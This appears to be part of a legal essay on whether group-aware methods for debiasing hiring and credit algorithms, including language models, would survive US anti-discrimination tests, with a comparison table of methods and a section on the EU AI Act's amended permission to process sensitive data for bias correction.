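A developer who wants to avoid a disparate-impact claim may look for a group-aware method. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably treat most such methods as affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny. They compare these methods to the University of Michigan's old admissions system, which gave minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale until the Supreme Court struck it down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Setting a different loan cutoff for each race has much the same effect as adding points, and in 1991 Congress prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race.

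Ho and Xiang doubt that developers can defend using race by pointing out that it is only one of many inputs, because that was also true at Michigan. They are somewhat more sympathetic to methods that use race in training but not in prediction, which at least look neutral, but they warn that these can backfire for the same reason that ignoring group membership did in the coaching example. If minority students take fewer elective computer science courses because they feel alienated in them, a model that must ignore race may reject good candidates. It would be hard to show that such a method has the close fit strict scrutiny requires when an available alternative is both more accurate and fairer.

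Methods that use proxies, such as a penalty based on names, carry less legal risk if a judge looks only at their form, but a judge could decide that the proxy is just a substitute for race.

Ho and Xiang draw their proposed defense from government-contracting cases, in which courts have allowed explicit racial remedies when a government had strong evidence of its own past discrimination and designed the remedy to match. They mainly discuss government bodies. For private employers, they cite Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), which concludes that the most plausible justification is a voluntary affirmative-action plan under Title VII.

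The contracting defense would suit an employer whose own managers gave prejudiced ratings better than a language-model developer, for whom it is a poor fit because the bias may come from internet text that other people wrote. Ho and Xiang also wrote before the 2023 admissions ruling, which made courts less receptive to racial preferences but left some room for using them to remedy specific past discrimination.

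In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim (2022) argues that a court should ask whether a method discriminates against anyone before asking whether affirmative action justifies it. The law doesn't forbid all awareness of race. For instance, employers may collect demographic data, and courts have allowed them to recruit from a more diverse pool. In Kim's view, a company that finds an arbitrary obstacle and removes it for everyone has not preferred one group over another.

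Kim also argues that there is no single correct model to use as a baseline. Building a model involves many choices about data, targets and settings, and different choices can produce equally good models that accept different people. An applicant whom one version would have accepted therefore can't claim that a fairer version took away something that belonged to them. She thinks that fixing unrepresentative data or redefining the target often isn't discrimination at all, but that some other strategies are probably illegal and many fall in between.

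The argument about obstacles is strong when the developer can show that something is wrong with the model apart from its racial results. In the example of prejudiced managers, club membership has nothing to do with skill, and a company that removed its influence would be doing roughly what *Griggs* required. The argument about the baseline is weaker, because an applicant doesn't need a right to the job to object to losing it for a racial reason. Judge Hardiman made the same point about school places. The Office of Legal Counsel would object even to a neutral change if it were made for a racial reason.

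Whether a training method counts as neutral depends largely on the developer's goal. A developer who trains a model to give the same résumé the same score under any name is trying to make race irrelevant to the decision, while one who trains it to select more Black applicants is trying to change that group's share of those selected. A court could accept the first goal and reject the second even if both developers used group labels.

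### Limiting how well a variable may predict race

Fagan proposes regulating proxies directly by capping how well a variable may predict race. The rule would apply equally to every applicant and wouldn't require proof of anyone's motive. A lender could keep a useful variable that is weakly related to race but would have to drop one that nearly substitutes for race.

A cap on individual variables would miss proxies that work together. In the earlier example, each proxy explains 36 percent of the variation in group membership and would pass a cap of 40 percent, but fifty of them together explain about 96 percent. The problem is worse for language models, because text has no fixed list of variables. A regulator could instead cap how well the whole text predicts race, but the résumé experiments suggest that meeting a strict cap would mean deleting thousands of words, including some that matter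 for the job. Checking compliance would also require knowing or estimating people's race.

### A duty to look for better models

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Pauline Kim and others, argues that because different models can perform equally well, a company can often find one with a smaller disparity and little or no loss of performance. The paper proposes that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for such a model before they use one to make decisions about jobs, housing or credit. This would shift much of the work from the worker, who under Title VII may have to identify the alternative, to the company, which can train it.

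Laufer and colleagues agree that such models often exist but point out limits to the search for them. Finding the model with the smallest disparity at a given level of accuracy can be computationally intractable in the worst case, although practical searches may still do well. A more serious problem is that someone looking back at a fixed set of applicants can almost always find a rule that would have produced a smaller gap, but that rule may do no better on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore think the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness and can't define a less discriminatory algorithm by numbers alone.

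### Choosing one model out of 100

Suppose a developer trains 100 hiring models without group labels. They differ only in their random starting weights and are about equally accurate. The developer then runs them all on past applicants whose race is known and keeps the one whose selection rates for Black and White applicants are closest. This method is label-free but not strictly blind, because the developer uses applicants' race to choose the model.

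The developer has a good argument under the classification test. No model received anyone's race, and the chosen one will score every new applicant by the same rule. The labels belonged to past applicants, and the developer used them only to calculate totals. Choosing one of 100 models also lets in very little group information, at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, whereas training with group labels could adjust millions of weights in response to them.

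The opposing argument is that the procedure as a whole uses race to decide which model applicants will face. If the developer trained a billion models, choosing among them would start to resemble training with group labels. It is hard to say how many models it would take for the choice to become a racial classification, and a judge is unlikely to decide that by calculating how many bits of information the choice adds.

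The purpose test is the most dangerous for the developer. By assumption, the models are otherwise about equally good, so the developer chose this one because of its racial effect. The developer could hardly argue that it would have made the same choice anyway, because someone who ignored race would have had only a 1 percent chance of picking this model at random. A developer who used the same procedure to find the model with the *fewest* Black hires would be discriminating on purpose, and if courts treat both directions alike, the well-meaning developer would fail the test too.

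The developer could reply, as Pauline Kim argues, that removing an unjustified disparity differs from creating one. The developer could also cite *Ricci*, in which the Court allowed employers to consider fairness to every race while designing a test. Timing would therefore matter, because comparing the models before any of them has scored a real applicant looks like design, while replacing a model after seeing who passed looks more like New Haven throwing out its exam results.

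The developer does best under the effects test, since the chosen model has the smallest measured disparity. A worker could even cite a refusal to use that model in a disparate-impact claim. But the model could still be unlawful, because even the smallest of the 100 gaps may be large and unjustified.

The measured gap may also understate the true one. Suppose all 100 models have a true gap of 8 percentage points, and each measurement is typically off by 2 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the model with the smallest measured gap will measure about 3 points, but its true gap will still be 8. If the true gaps also vary around 8, typically by 2 points, the selected model will measure about 1 point and have a true gap of about 4.5. In practice the errors will be correlated because all the models are tested on the same people, and this would usually make the understatement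 smaller. The developer can check its size by measuring the selected model again on applicants who weren't used to choose it.

The 100 models partly resemble the race-blind alternative maps that plaintiffs in voting cases must now produce under *Callais*, since the developer trained them without using race and can compare their accuracy. A worker might therefore use the winning model as evidence that an employer could have avoided a disparity.

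A developer can't use the analogy to justify adopting the winning method. An alternative map is evidence of what a state could have done, but *Callais* doesn't say that a state may choose a map because of its racial balance. Title VII also has its own provision on alternative practices, and an employer, unlike a state, can't defend a disparity by citing political goals.

### How the methods compare

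The table applies the three tests to each family of methods. The legal ratings are predictions that assume a private employer in the United States. "Exposed" means a disparity is likely to remain, which would be unlawful only if the employer couldn't justify it.

| Method | Where group information enters | Classification test | Purpose test | Effects test | Evidence that it reduces bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
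| Strictly blind training objectives, such as BLIND | Nowhere | Low risk | Low risk unless the developer has a group target | Exposed | Weak |
| Deleting identity words or their proxies | Word lists | Low risk | Low to moderate risk | Exposed | Moderate, but gaps usually remain |
| Giving more weight to mistakes, with settings chosen by group results | Choice of settings | Uncertain | Moderate to high risk | Often exposed | Good for some planted shortcuts, weak for natural gaps |
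| Penalties based on names or group descriptions | Training objective | Uncertain | Moderate risk | Often exposed | Moderate, mostly from the inventors' own tests |
| Swapping identity terms in the data | Training data | Low to moderate risk | Low to moderate risk | Exposed | Strong for name swaps, weak for group gaps |
| Rewarding consistent answers across groups | Training objective | Low to moderate risk | Low to moderate risk | Uncertain | Mixed |
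| Erasing group directions from vectors | Data used to find the directions | Uncertain | Moderate risk | Less exposed if the gap closes | Strong for edited résumés, mixed for group gaps |
| General alignment training | Raters' judgments and written principles | Low risk | Low risk | Exposed | Strong for explicit stereotypes, unreliable for indirect cues |
| Choosing among blind models by group gap | Choice of model | Uncertain | High risk | Less exposed | Moderate, from data other than text |
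| Training for equal selection rates | Group labels in training | High risk | High risk | Less exposed | Moderate, but can harm some members of the group |
| Separate cutoffs for each group | Every decision | Very high risk | High risk | Least exposed | Strong, because the cutoffs can equalize selection rates directly |

Swapping identity terms and erasing group directions are both group-aware, but they rate better than separate cutoffs because the finished model applies the same procedure to everyone. They are also easier to defend as attempts to stop race from affecting the decision. A developer who tuned either method until a group reached a chosen share would lose much of that advantage.

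### The European Union's different approach

EU law explicitly lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, putting the permission in a new Article 4a and extending it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A company that trains a general-purpose language model can now rely on it too.

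The permission covers what EU law calls special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the processing must be strictly necessary, and the developer may use special-category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. The developer must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

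Lawmakers considered a looser standard. According to a summary on Mondaq, the EU's data-protection bodies urged them to allow such processing only where the risk from bias is serious enough. The final agreement restored the standard of strict necessity.

These conditions could favor methods that need little real data about people. Karvonen and Marks used artificial scenarios to find the directions for race and gender. If that works for a given model, a developer would have trouble showing that removing the same bias requires data on the ethnic origin of real applicants. Artificial data can't be used to measure a gap among real applicants, though, because it doesn't show how actual groups fare. The deletion rule may also make it harder to check later whether a bias has returned.

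The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps against it. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, reports that the rules for the category that includes hiring software will apply from December 2, 2027. Article 4a does not require providers of other systems to look for bias.

A US developer who collects applicants' race to correct a model may be creating evidence of a racial purpose, while Article 4a expressly permits a European developer who meets its conditions to process the data. But the article governs only the use of data, so it doesn't authorize an employer to apply a different cutoff to each ethnic group. That would still have to comply with European discrimination law.
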